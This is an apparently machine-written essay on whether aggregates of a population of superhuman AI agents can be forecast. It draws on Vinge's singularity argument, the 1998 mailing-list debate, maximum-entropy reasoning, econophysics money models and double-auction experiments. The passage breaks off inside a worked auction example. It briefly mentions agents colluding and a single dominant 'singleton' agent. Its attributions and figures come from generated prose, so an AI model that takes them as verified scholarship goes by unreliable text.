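# Why populations of superhuman agents may be predictable when the individual agents are not

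## The claim that the world after superhuman intelligence is unknowable, and the replies of 1998

A superhuman agent is a system that pursues goals and outperforms the best humans at most intellectual work, so humans cannot foresee its particular choices. This does not by itself make a world with many such agents unpredictable, because many familiar populations are easier to predict than their members. Nobody can follow a single molecule of air around the inside of a car tyre, but any mechanic can say that the pressure will rise on a hot day. The mechanic relies on an aggregate regularity, a pattern in a total, average, price or distribution over many agents (or molecules) that holds whatever most individuals do.

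Writers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether such regularities would survive the arrival of superhuman agents. The quarrel began over one word, "unknowable".

### Vinge's argument of 1993

The word "singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw several routes: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might become so close that users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself.

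Vinge argued for a break in history by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection works, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try out solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge concluded that machines running such simulations faster still would put us in a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He also saw no reason for progress to stop at the first generation, since those machines could design better ones.

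Vinge called the event the Singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence that forecasters could not see past it came from science fiction writers like himself. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. This is thin evidence. It shows that novelists found it hard to write a convincing superhuman character, but a novelist needs particular acts and speeches, while an economist might be content with a growth rate.

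Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from strong superhumanity, which is more than a gain in speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. He believed that thinking about the strong kind would produce the best guesses about the later world, and his claim of unknowability mainly concerns that kind.

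Summaries of this position often use the phrase "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole from behind which no signal returns, but whether the phrase is Vinge's own is open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky used "the Event Horizon" as his label for one of three schools of thought about the Singularity, in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The LessWrong entry on the term puts Vinge's name beside that label. In the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a participant called Michael Lorrey wrote of an "event horizon". Vinge accepted "prediction horizon" there as part of what he meant, but he preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggested to him the sort of past change that flexible human minds could absorb. He took his metaphor from general relativity and had in mind a place where a smooth simple model fails and "some more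 complicated description is necessary". This is a weaker claim than unknowability, because it allows that the world after the Singularity can still be described.

One forecast in Vinge's 1993 paper fits poorly with the claim that the world after superhuman intelligence is unknowable. Vinge held that no government could stop the Singularity, even if all of them feared it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first. This is a forecast about a population of competitors, and he made it without knowing anything about any particular government or laboratory. His critics would ask why the same reasoning should stop working once the competitors were superhuman.

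### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that talk about the Singularity was too wide-ranging to examine properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people optimistic about what technology would do for human life. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted the main contributions in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

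Hanson's own comment criticized Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. He denied that creatures can never understand those more intelligent than themselves. Goldfish, he argued, fail to understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. Humans have abstract thought, language and sciences of mind, so he expected them to grasp the general nature of far more capable minds, even if this required concepts that nobody had yet developed. He saw no sharp horizon, writing that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

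This argument is about understanding, but a person may understand in general how a chess program works and still fail to guess its next move. Hal Finney, another list member, offered a version that does not depend on understanding. He pointed out that insects probably understand nothing, yet they predict some human behaviour (Finney and colleagues). Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would indeed have tried to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived beside us on an equally crude model. By analogy, humans might predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly all of their thought. Finney did not pursue a difficulty with this analogy. Natural selection fitted those insects to humans over many generations of contact, and even so, the butterflies' model of large animals did not cover newer threats such as insecticide.

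Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point, though his intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim. He found a mild version "very credible", in which progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than in the past. He had even come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human, but would draw extraordinarily good intuition from an enormous unconscious apparatus. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, told the list on 7 September that he was "mostly satisfied" that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson thought the central issue was now how soon and how fast the change would come. In a later interview with Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, Vinge still called the world after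 the change "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas that went by the name of the Singularity: Verticality (very rapid change), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He was not at all sure that the third would hold even if the first two did. He noted that Unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it implies that we can know nothing about the later world. Someone who really believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not know what any present action would lead to. Bostrom thought some things were predictable. He expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonization, spreading through space as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought we could infer something about what it built from its creators' values. If there were several independent,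 competing agents, we could predict some aspects of their behaviour from considerations of economic rationality, though he suspected that there might not be several.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took the claim apart differently, into three hypotheses that Vinge needed all at once:

- Dominant AI: within a few decades, AIs will emerge that dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
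- Incomprehensibility: if they do, humans will be unable to make predictions beyond that point.
- Defeatism: new technology will make possible whatever the laws of physics allow, so prediction is pointless.

Nielsen thought the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. He argued that predicting an event means giving different probabilities to different outcomes, which doesn't require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but the available information supported a very high probability that he would. By that standard, a forecaster who can only rule out some futures has still predicted something, and Nielsen suggested looking to physics and the theory of computation for ways to rule them out. Although he was one of the optimists, he was much less confident about society. He was not sure we could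 say how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, because this had proved so hard in the twentieth century even for the society we have. Anyone who hopes to forecast the economy of superhuman agents has the same difficulty.

Yudkowsky made the fullest case against predicting such a world. He argued that when people imagine life after the Singularity, they change one feature of today's world and leave the rest at defaults they haven't examined. Those defaults ultimately come from evolution, the large-scale behaviour of matter, or "mortal game theory", and he concluded that "None of these principles survive". Evolution, he said, can sometimes beat intelligent design but not superintelligent design, so a superior force will annul whatever evolution has imposed. Large-scale physics is wasteful because a basketball in flight uses septillions of particles, each of which could be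 an element of a quantum computer, to compute one simple curve. A superintelligence would replace it with a simulated ball and keep the spare computing power. On game theory, he only asked whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent that an outsider could identify as an agent.

Damien Broderick, a science writer, took nearly the opposite view in the same collection. He conceded that the lessons of human history might all fail after the middle of the twenty-first century, "except, perhaps, the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics".

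Yudkowsky's basketball example shows that familiar objects may vanish, but not that limits will. The matter that made up the ball can do only a limited amount of computing, as he assumes in the example. His point about evolution is a good objection to expecting superhuman bodies or instincts to look evolved. It is a weaker objection to expecting that, among many designed agents, those that make more copies of themselves will become more common, because that holds no matter who designed them. His questions about game theory are the most serious, because if the answer to the last one is that there will be only one agent, economics has nothing to study.

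### What a forecast can be a forecast of

The formal comments were mostly about superhuman minds and seldom about groups of them. The clearest account of imperfect prediction came earlier that summer, on the mailing list. Another member, Eugene, had argued that nobody has a consistent theory even of human action, and that a superintelligence might be an "ergodic" system, by which he meant an intrinsically unpredictable one. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied on 17 July that people can predict ergodic systems, only "not perfectly accurately". The mathematical meaning of the word also counts against Eugene's argument. In mathematics, a system is ergodic if, over a long time, the share of time it spends in each region of its possible states does not depend on where it started. Its long-run averages can therefore be known even if nobody can predict its state at a distant moment.

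Hanson added a warning that applies to his own side. Almost any theory becomes consistent with almost any observation once a noise term is added, so consistency is weak evidence for a theory. A good theory differs from a bad one in how much probability it gave beforehand to what then happened. Five days later Hanson asked Eugene to justify the idea of a date beyond which prediction becomes especially hard, since forecasts always get worse the further ahead they look. He wrote that "a vast region of predictability" lies between a wind-up toy and an incomprehensible god.

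A modest claim worth testing is that humans can forecast some aggregates of a population of superhuman agents better than if they knew nothing, without a model of how any one agent thinks. How modest the claim is depends on the kind of forecast, and the electricity supply of a small town illustrates four kinds.

To forecast an individual act, such as the man at number 12 putting his kettle on at 7:04, one has to know the man. The supply company can forecast a total, such as the town's electricity demand at seven on a cold weekday, quite well without knowing him. A forecast of a distribution would give the share of households that use more than twice the average, without naming them. The capacity of the line into the town sets an upper bound on demand, whatever anybody in the town wants.

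An accurate forecast of a total can leave out important information. A town's electricity use might come from two thousand similar households or from a hundred households and a smelter, and for anyone who cares who has influence in the town, that difference matters more than the total. A reliable upper bound can also tell us almost nothing, for example if the power line could carry fifty times what people ever use. In one of the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Damien Sullivan pictured human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest rise in national output. The economist's forecast would have been right but of little use, because it missed what had happened to the people.

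Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commentators, made a related complaint. He thought published predictions of population or oil prices might be fairly accurate, but that such figures no longer measured how civilization was developing. He also distrusted extrapolation, which supports a forecast only when someone can explain why the trend should continue. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. By his account, people had projected the growth of population and then of energy use, and both had slowed. They had next projected expansion into space, and before that had time to slow, they had turned to the memory and speed of computers.

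### Four grounds for an aggregate regularity

Insurers can predict the total number of deaths among their policyholders because individual deviations largely average out. If each of 100,000 policyholders independently has a one per cent chance of dying this year, the insurer expects 1,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of the square root of 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 31. The typical error is therefore roughly three per cent, although the insurer cannot name one person who will die. With 100 policyholders, the expected number of deaths and the standard deviation are both about one, so the forecast is worth very little. Averaging works only if individuals deviate from the average more or less independently and no single one is big enough to move the total. An epidemic violates the first condition because it raises many people's risk at once. Even when both conditions hold, the forecaster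 must still get the mean from elsewhere. Insurers get it from records of past deaths, but nobody has such records for superhuman agents.

Predictions based on budgets do not require many agents or independent choices. A family may spend its money on anything it likes, but over a year it cannot spend more than its income, its savings and what it can borrow. An economist who knows those three sums can put an upper limit on the family's spending without knowing its tastes. The same goes for a budget of energy or computation. Max More, a philosopher and another of the 1998 commentators, relied on this when he argued that a superintelligence would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others" to change the world drastically. The reasoning fails if the forecaster has miscounted the budget, and an agent cleverer than the forecaster may find a source of income or computation that the forecaster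 left out. Yudkowsky's basketball is one example of where it might look.

A strawberry market shows how equilibrium can make prices predictable. Sellers who ask too much see that they will have fruit left over and cut their prices, while sellers who ask too little sell out early and charge more the next week. The price drifts toward the competitive equilibrium, at which buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell. An observer who knows roughly how big the crop is and what people will pay can forecast that price without interviewing the traders. This is the regularity behind Bostrom's remark about economic rationality. It holds when there are many buyers and sellers, none of them is large enough to set the price alone, and they can switch to a rival and have time to adjust. It also requires that stealing the strawberries be harder than paying for them, a condition that people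 thinking about superhuman agents perhaps should not take for granted.

Selection is the change in a population when some types are copied or survive more than others, and antibiotic resistance is an everyday example. A doctor who gives the same drug to thousands of patients can expect resistant bacteria to become more common, without knowing which bacterium will mutate or how. An essay on evolution that Vinge attached to his replies used this example, describing how a medical inconvenience of the 1950s and 1960s had grown into an intense struggle. Selection requires that types differ, that their copies inherit the difference, and that the difference affects how many copies there are. Vinge pointed out that bacteria also pass genes between very different types, so little is ever lost, and a type that loses now may supply the solution to a later problem. From selection alone, one can forecast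 which types will become common, but less reliably which will vanish, and one can tell little about timing without also knowing the rates of copying.

All four grounds may fail together if there is only one agent, or one so far ahead that the others do not matter. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton. In such a world there are no other agents to average over, so one mind's peculiarities directly shape the total. Without rival buyers or sellers there is no market price, and selection cannot operate when one agent decides what may be copied. A money budget hardly constrains an agent that controls whoever issues the money. Limits on energy and matter still apply, but they determine only what the agent cannot do, not what it will do. Anders Sandberg, who also commented in 1998, thought it unlikely that any group could get that far ahead,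 because so many others would be working on the same things. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were less sure, and the examples of gases and strawberries cannot settle the question.

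## Forecasting a gas from its totals

A sealed half-litre bottle of air at room temperature holds about 10²² molecules. Each moves at several hundred metres a second and collides with others billions of times a second, yet the pressure in the bottle stays constant if the temperature does not change. A physicist can predict that pressure from the volume of the bottle and the total energy with which its molecules move.

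### Why the gauge holds still

Gas pressure comes from molecules bouncing off the walls. A molecule of mass m that moves back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart hits the right-hand wall v/2L times a second. Each hit gives the wall a push of 2mv, so the molecule's average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding these forces over all the molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure, which is the sum of mv² divided by the volume. A gas at rest has no favoured direction, so movement between these two walls accounts for a third of the total energy of motion. The pressure is therefore two thirds of the total energy of motion divided by the volume, and we can calculate it without knowing the speed of any particular molecule. Molecules also hit one another, but these collisions only pass momentum and energy from one molecule to another.

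This formula gives an average, and the needle could still fluctuate around it. Suppose we add n independent quantities, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The sum has mean nμ, and because the variances add to nσ², the sum's standard deviation is σ√n. Its relative fluctuation is therefore σ/(μ√n), which is the general rule behind the insurer's three per cent error. By the law of large numbers, the average of these quantities converges to μ as n grows, and its typical distance from μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

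For the energy of motion of one molecule, σ is about 0.82 times μ. An average over 100 molecules typically differs from μ by about 8 per cent, and an average over 10,000 by about 0.8 per cent. Over 10²² molecules, the typical difference is less than one part in a hundred billion, which is too small for any gauge to detect.

Having many molecules would do little to make a gas's pressure predictable if their mean energy drifted. In an insulated bottle the mean stays constant, because collisions conserve energy and no heat gets in or out. If the bottle stands in the sun, the pressure rises, and the forecaster has to find out how much heat got in to predict by how much.

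The molecules must also be nearly independent of one another. A collision links the speeds of two molecules, but the link fades as each hits others, so knowing one molecule's speed barely helps predict the speed of another across the bottle. When molecules move in step, the pressure varies. In a sound wave, vast numbers of them crowd together and thin out at the same time, and an eardrum registers the change. If the parts of a system depend on one another strongly enough, their average can fluctuate nearly as much as a single part does, however many parts there are.

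### Jaynes's method and the die

Physicists can also forecast what share of the molecules will have each energy. The share falls exponentially as energy rises. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains why in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006, since revised), an online notebook entry. If one molecule has an extra unit of energy, the others have one unit less to share, which leaves them fewer possible arrangements. Each further unit cuts the number of arrangements by roughly the same factor. Ludwig Boltzmann postulated that every arrangement compatible with the totals is equally likely, so the probability that a molecule has a given energy is proportional to the number of arrangements left for the others.

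In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that the last step was a general rule of reasoning that did not depend on molecules. He noticed that the entropy of Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs had the same form as Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty in messages. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, his paper argued that both follow from the same underlying logic. His method assigns probabilities when a forecaster knows only some averages. Jaynes later illustrated it with a problem that has become a standard exercise, for example in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*. Someone has rolled a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. What probability should we give each face on the next roll?

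1. List the possible states. For the die these are the faces 1 to 6, with unknown probabilities p₁ to p₆.
2. Write what is known as constraints. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average 1×p₁ + 2×p₂ + ... + 6×p₆ must equal 4.5.
3. Among all the sets of probabilities that satisfy the constraints, choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is minus the sum of p × log p over the faces. Entropy is zero if one face is certain, and reaches its maximum of about 1.79 (using natural logarithms) if all six are equally likely.
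4. Solve for the probabilities. Calculus gives a formula of the form p = Ce^(λx) for face x. The number C makes the probabilities add up to 1, and one adjusts λ until the average is right.

For an average of 4.5, λ is about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower face. The probabilities for faces 1 to 6 are about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

Many other dice would also average 4.5, such as one that lands on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half. Jaynes rejected that die because choosing it would mean claiming knowledge we do not have, namely that 1, 2, 3 and 6 never come up. One can also defend the maximum-entropy choice by counting. In 1,000 rolls, the number of orders that produce a given set of frequencies grows roughly as e raised to the power of 1,000 times the entropy. The maximum-entropy frequencies have an entropy of about 1.61,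 compared with 0.69 for the half-and-half die, so they can come about in over 10³⁹⁰ times as many ways.

Shalizi accepts the counting but denies that it supports a general rule of inference. Suppose we draw many very large samples from equally likely outcomes and keep only those with a certain average. Almost all the samples we keep will look like the maximum-entropy solution. In his view the method is a shortcut for this calculation, and it works for a gas because the physicist sees only totals and because treating all arrangements as equally likely describes molecules well. Neither condition holds for the die. We could have asked for the full record of rolls, and a fair die would practically never average 4.5 over 1,000 rolls, so the die is almost certainly loaded, and the loading need not produce an exponential distribution.

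He also objects that the method yields only exponential-family distributions, while many distributions found in practice are of other kinds, and that it requires the expected value to match the observed one. This requirement can go badly wrong when a quantity is usually either high or low and seldom in between. In some models of random networks, for example, the fitted average describes a network that the model would hardly ever produce.

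The dispute continues among people who use the method in economics. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, by the economists Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), fits the method into ordinary probability theory by treating known averages as restrictions on the prior, the probabilities one holds before seeing the data. Shalizi cites the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld for the opposite conclusion, that maximum entropy and Bayesian updating conflict.

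### What a failed forecast reveals

Jaynes argued that if an analysis includes every constraint actually at work, experiments are overwhelmingly likely to find the maximum-entropy distribution. A clear failure therefore shows that the forecaster left out a constraint, which is why Jaynes considered failures the most instructive results.

Jaynes tried this on real dice. In the mid-nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. *Wolf's Dice* reports that some faces came up significantly more often than others, so the forecast based only on a die having six faces fails. Jaynes looked for physical causes. The pits drilled for the spots remove more material from the six than from the one, which shifts the centre of gravity, and he suspected that the maker had cut one of the dice slightly too long between the three and the four.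 Adding a constraint for each fault removed most of the discrepancy for that die.

Jaynes's explanation is a good one, but it did not come from the entropy calculation. He knew how people make dice, and he proposed the faults after he had seen the rolls. If every failed prediction is put down to a missing constraint, no result can count against the method itself. As Hanson warned in 1998, a theory that can fit almost any observation gains little support from fitting a particular one. The evidence for a constraint found this way has to come from new data, such as the next 20,000 rolls.

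The list of states can also be wrong. According to MIT's *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, the method requires first identifying the states in which the system can exist. Nineteenth-century physicists miscalculated how much heat it takes to warm various gases because they assumed that a molecule could spin with any amount of energy. The energies actually come in steps, and at low temperatures many molecules cannot reach even the first one. Everyone can see the six faces of a die, but someone forecasting superhuman agents would have to list what those agents could do, and the agents are by definition better than the forecaster at thinking of possibilities.

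### Random payments between gamblers

Jaynes's rule needs only a list of states and some averages, so people can apply it to an economy. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot wrote in 1960 of the "great temptation" to compare payments with collisions between gas molecules, according to *Colloquium* (2009), a review of the field. He pursued the comparison only briefly because it leads to an exponential distribution, and economists since Vilfredo Pareto had described the wealth of the rich with a power law, in which very large fortunes are far more common.

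Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000) took up the idea again in *Statistical mechanics of money*. The two physicists argued that money resembles energy because ordinary people and firms cannot make it and can only pass it on, so the total in a closed economy stays the same. In their simulation, every agent starts with the same amount. The computer repeatedly picks two agents at random, then picks one of them at random as the winner, and the loser pays the winner some amount. If the loser cannot afford it, nothing happens.

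At first the holdings spread out symmetrically around the starting amount. But no agent can fall below zero, so agents pile up at the bottom while a few climb far above the average. The distribution becomes an exponential, P(m) = (1/T)e^(−m/T), where T is the average amount of money per agent. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko call T the temperature. Besides simulating the system, they derived the formula from the fact that when two parts of the system are combined, their money adds while their probabilities multiply. The exponential is the function that turns sums into products. It also has the greatest entropy of any distribution with a given average, so Jaynes's procedure gives the same result.

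If everyone starts with £100, in the end about 63 per cent of agents (one minus 1/e) have less than that, half have less than £69, and the richest tenth hold about a third of the money. No agent has any skill, and each agent's holding keeps rising and falling while the overall distribution stays the same.

An outsider can use the distribution without knowing any individual buyer. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko imagine a monopolist who sells cars to this population. At a price p, the number of agents who can afford one is proportional to e^(−p/T), so the seller's income is proportional to p × e^(−p/T). Income is highest when p equals T, the average holding, and at that price only 37 per cent of agents can afford a car.

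The final distribution stayed the same under several changes to the rules. Agents could exchange one unit at a time, a random share of the pair's average money, or a random share of the whole system's average. The distribution also stayed the same when agents took turns as firms that borrowed capital, hired workers and sold products, and when the direction of payment between each pair was fixed, much as money flows from an employer to a worker and on to a grocer. However, with one-unit payments the system approached it so much more slowly that its progress was plotted on a time scale 500 times longer. Someone who knew only the total could therefore have forecast the final distribution, but not when the system would reach it.

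Allowing debt keeps the distribution exponential but changes its starting point and temperature. In one run, where the average holding was 1,000 and each agent could owe up to 800, the distribution started at −800 and its temperature rose to 1,800. Holdings became more unequal because the debt limit had changed, even though the agents behaved exactly as before.

Saving changes the shape of the distribution. In a model by Chakraborti and Chakrabarti, which Drăgulescu and Yakovenko discuss, each agent keeps a fixed share of its money out of every trade. One bad trade can't ruin anyone, so few agents are near zero and the most common holding is above it. According to *Statistical mechanics of money, debt, and energy consumption* (2010), if some agents save much more than others, the distribution also grows a power-law tail like Pareto's. Taxing each payment and sharing the revenue equally also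 shrinks the poorest group. In all these cases the average stays at M/N (the total money divided by the number of agents) because it depends only on conservation, but the share of agents who are poor or very rich depends on what the agents do.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko traced the difference to a symmetry. The exponential holds if every transfer is as likely as its reverse, but it can fail if the chance of a payment depends asymmetrically on how much money the two sides have. For example, the exponential generally disappears if the loser pays a fixed share of his own money, but it holds if he pays the same share of the pair's combined money.

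### The objection from production

In "Worrying trends in econophysics" (2006), the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod attacked this kind of modelling. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) reprints their abstract to dispute it. They complained that physicists ignored earlier work in economics, resisted rigorous statistics and expected to find universal regularities in many areas of economic life. Their main concern was the assumption that income is conserved. Exchange without production might roughly describe hunter-gatherers, they wrote, but in industrial economies "income is most definitely not conserved", because people produce things. A model of pure exchange therefore cannot explain how income arises.

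The objection is right about income, and Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had already conceded much of it. They claimed conservation only for money, and they warned against confusing its distribution with that of wealth, since people make and use up goods and prices change. Firms in their simulations produced goods, but the distribution of money stayed exponential because each sale only moved money from one agent to another. However, the narrow claim is hard to test. To keep money conserved, they had to count debts as negative money, which economists' official measures do not do, and they admitted that suitable statistics were hard to find. *Why Money Trickles Up* claims that the universal regularities were always there, and *Colloquium* reports an exponential distribution for the majority of the population in economic data. That agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that people trade like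 gas molecules, because many processes can produce an exponential.

The point about production matters more for an economy of superhuman agents than for ours. Forecasters of such an economy mostly ask how much it will make and who will own it, and neither is conserved. New computers would increase the agents' capacity to think, whereas collisions between molecules don't add to the energy of a gas in a bottle.

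### Where planning agents differ from molecules

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko wrote that their results would apply best to "a closed community of gamblers". They expected the results to apply more widely, because atoms follow strict laws and their exchanges of energy still look random. If many different people each follow a plan, the payments among them may look just as random. In 2000 this was still a hope, and they left a simulation with realistic strategies for future work.

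A population of superhuman agents could have some of the features that make a gas predictable. The agents might be very numerous, and over a short period they would share a fixed stock of machines and energy. If they pursued unrelated goals, many of their deviations from the average would cancel.

The symmetry is much less likely to hold among agents. A molecule's speed gives it no advantage in its next collision, but an agent with money can buy better information and more computing time, which improve its odds in the next trade. Payments would then depend on wealth in the lopsided way that breaks the exponential. Agents can also learn, so the rules of their trades may change over time, while the rules of molecular collisions stay the same. They can collude too. Twenty agents could agree to win from outsiders and pay only one another. Finally, agents can read the forecast and react to it.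 If the car buyers knew that the seller would charge the average holding, some of those just short of it would put off other purchases or share a car with a neighbour, and the 37 per cent forecast would be wrong.

Forecasting a gas from its totals relies on Boltzmann's assumption that all arrangements with the same totals are equally likely. A gas almost never ends up in a rare kind of arrangement because nothing steers it there, but a large part of planning is searching for rare and profitable arrangements. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, would make a physicist's forecast wrong in the same way, by steering the gas.

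If nobody can go into debt, at most one agent in ten can hold ten times the average or more, because a larger group would need more money than there is. This part of the forecast uses only the total and the number of agents, so it holds however the agents plan. The exponential law gives a much more precise figure, about one agent in 22,000, but it applies only to agents who trade like gamblers.

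## One auction with human, random and language-model traders

The gas model of money does not show how much planning changes an economy's totals. Economists can measure this by keeping a market's rules fixed and changing who trades in it. They have mostly used the double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at the same time, and anyone can accept the best offer on the other side. Most large stock and commodity exchanges use some form of it. Students, programs that bid at random and large language models have all traded in double auctions. In 2026, a group of language models traded with the same private price limits as a class of students had more than sixty years earlier.

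### Markets in a classroom

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), the economist Vernon Smith described markets he had run in class since 1955. He split the class at random into buyers and sellers and gave each student a card with a private number, which was the most a buyer could pay for one unit of an imaginary good or the least a seller could accept. He told the students to count the difference between their number and the price as profit, and never to trade at a loss. Each trading period lasted five to ten minutes. Anyone could raise a hand and shout an offer, and two people who agreed on a price dropped out until the next period, when everyone started again with the same card.

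In the first test, eleven buyers held cards from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers held cards with the same eleven values. At a price of $2.25, five buyers would want a unit but seven sellers would offer one, so some sellers would have to cut their price. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers would be willing to trade, so economic theory predicts a competitive equilibrium of six trades at that price.

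None of the students could have worked out the predicted price of $2.00, because they didn't know each other's cards. In the first period they made five trades at an average price of $1.80. The average reached $2.02 in the third period and was $2.03 in the last two. Smith measured how closely prices gathered around the prediction by taking their standard deviation from $2.00 as a percentage of $2.00. This measure fell from 11.8 per cent in the first period to 3.5 per cent, or about 7 cents, in the fifth.

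The no-loss rule allowed other results. As Smith pointed out, the $3.25 buyer could have bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on. All 22 people would have traded without breaking a rule, and nobody would have gained anything. The largest possible total gain is $7.50, which the class gets if the six highest buyers trade with the six lowest sellers, in any pairing. In Smith's records, exactly those twelve people traded in the fifth period, so the class gained the full $7.50.

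In most of his other tests, prices also moved toward the predicted level. In one, theory predicted $10.75, and the average price rose from $5.29 to $10.90 over four periods. In another, the average price stayed more than 20 cents above the predicted $3.10 in all four periods. Smith could not imagine a real market approaching equilibrium unless its traders learned from one period to the next.

### Choosing at random within a budget

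In the same year, the economist Gary Becker published an argument that required no learning. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) summarizes his result: consumers who choose at random among the things they can afford still buy less of a good when its price rises.

Suppose a thousand shoppers each have £60 to spend on apples and bread, and each spends a random share of it on apples. The average share is about half, so at £1 an apple they buy about 30 each. If the price doubles to £2 and they again choose at random, they buy about 15 each. Some shoppers will happen to buy more than before, but average demand halves because each shopper can now afford at most 30 apples instead of 60.

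The fall by half depends on the random choices as well as the budget. A planner who needs exactly 25 apples will buy 25 at either price. For shoppers like that, the budget only guarantees that the most anyone can buy falls from 60 apples to 30 when the price rises to £2.

Sunder also notes that Becker assumed an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices until demand equals supply. Becker therefore did not show whether such shoppers could find the right price without one.

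### Programs that bid at random

Shyam Sunder and Dan Gode found an answer by accident. After the press blamed the 1987 stock market crash on automated trading, Sunder taught a course on automated trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by keyboard. Theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and their prices soon settled in the low eighties. He then had them write programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded, but their prices also settled in the predicted range, though with more fluctuation.

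The students wanted to compete against a program by Sunder, so he and Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. When selling, it asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and when buying, it bid a random price between zero and its value. Twelve copies also traded close to the equilibrium price, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared human traders with two kinds of random program. Duffy's (2004) survey, *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes the design and results. One kind of program could not make an offer that would lose it money. The other could bid or ask any amount up to 200, whatever the unit was worth to it. Neither kind had any memory. Allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the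 largest gain possible, averaged 97.6 per cent for people, 98.7 per cent for the programs with the no-loss rule, and 78.3 per cent for the programs without it.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, independent of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. If this held in general, a forecaster could predict the efficiency of a market of superhuman agents from its rules.

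### How a market without losses can waste gains

In a small example market, three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 3, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. The total gain is largest if the buyers at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers at 2 and 5, which gives 18 − 7 = 11. The prices only affect how these traders split the gain.

Suppose the buyer at 8 gets to the seller at 2 first and pays 6. The seller at 9 then asks for 9.50 before the seller at 5 has said anything, and the buyer at 10 accepts. All four traders have made a profit. But the only ones left are a buyer who will pay at most 3 and a seller who needs at least 5, so trading stops with a total gain of 6 + 1 = 7. The market has lost 4 because a seller with a cost of 9 supplied a unit that the seller at 5 could have supplied. Other orders of trading do worse still:

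| Trades (buyer's value – seller's cost) | Total gain | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10–2 and 8–5, or 10–5 and 8–2 | 11 | 100% |
| 8–2 and 10–9 | 7 | 64% |
| 3–2 and 10–5 | 6 | 55% |
| 10–9, 8–5 and 3–2 | 5 | 45% |

Random bidding seldom leads to the bad outcomes. Suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. The buyer bids a random amount up to its value, the seller asks a random amount between its cost and 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The market then ends with the full gain of 11 about 86 per cent of the time and a gain of 7 about 7 per cent of the time. The average gain is about 10.4, or 94 per cent of the maximum. The seller at 9 asks for more than 9, and the buyer at 10 bids that much only one time in ten, so those two trade in only 5 per cent of their meetings. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 trade in 40 per cent of theirs.

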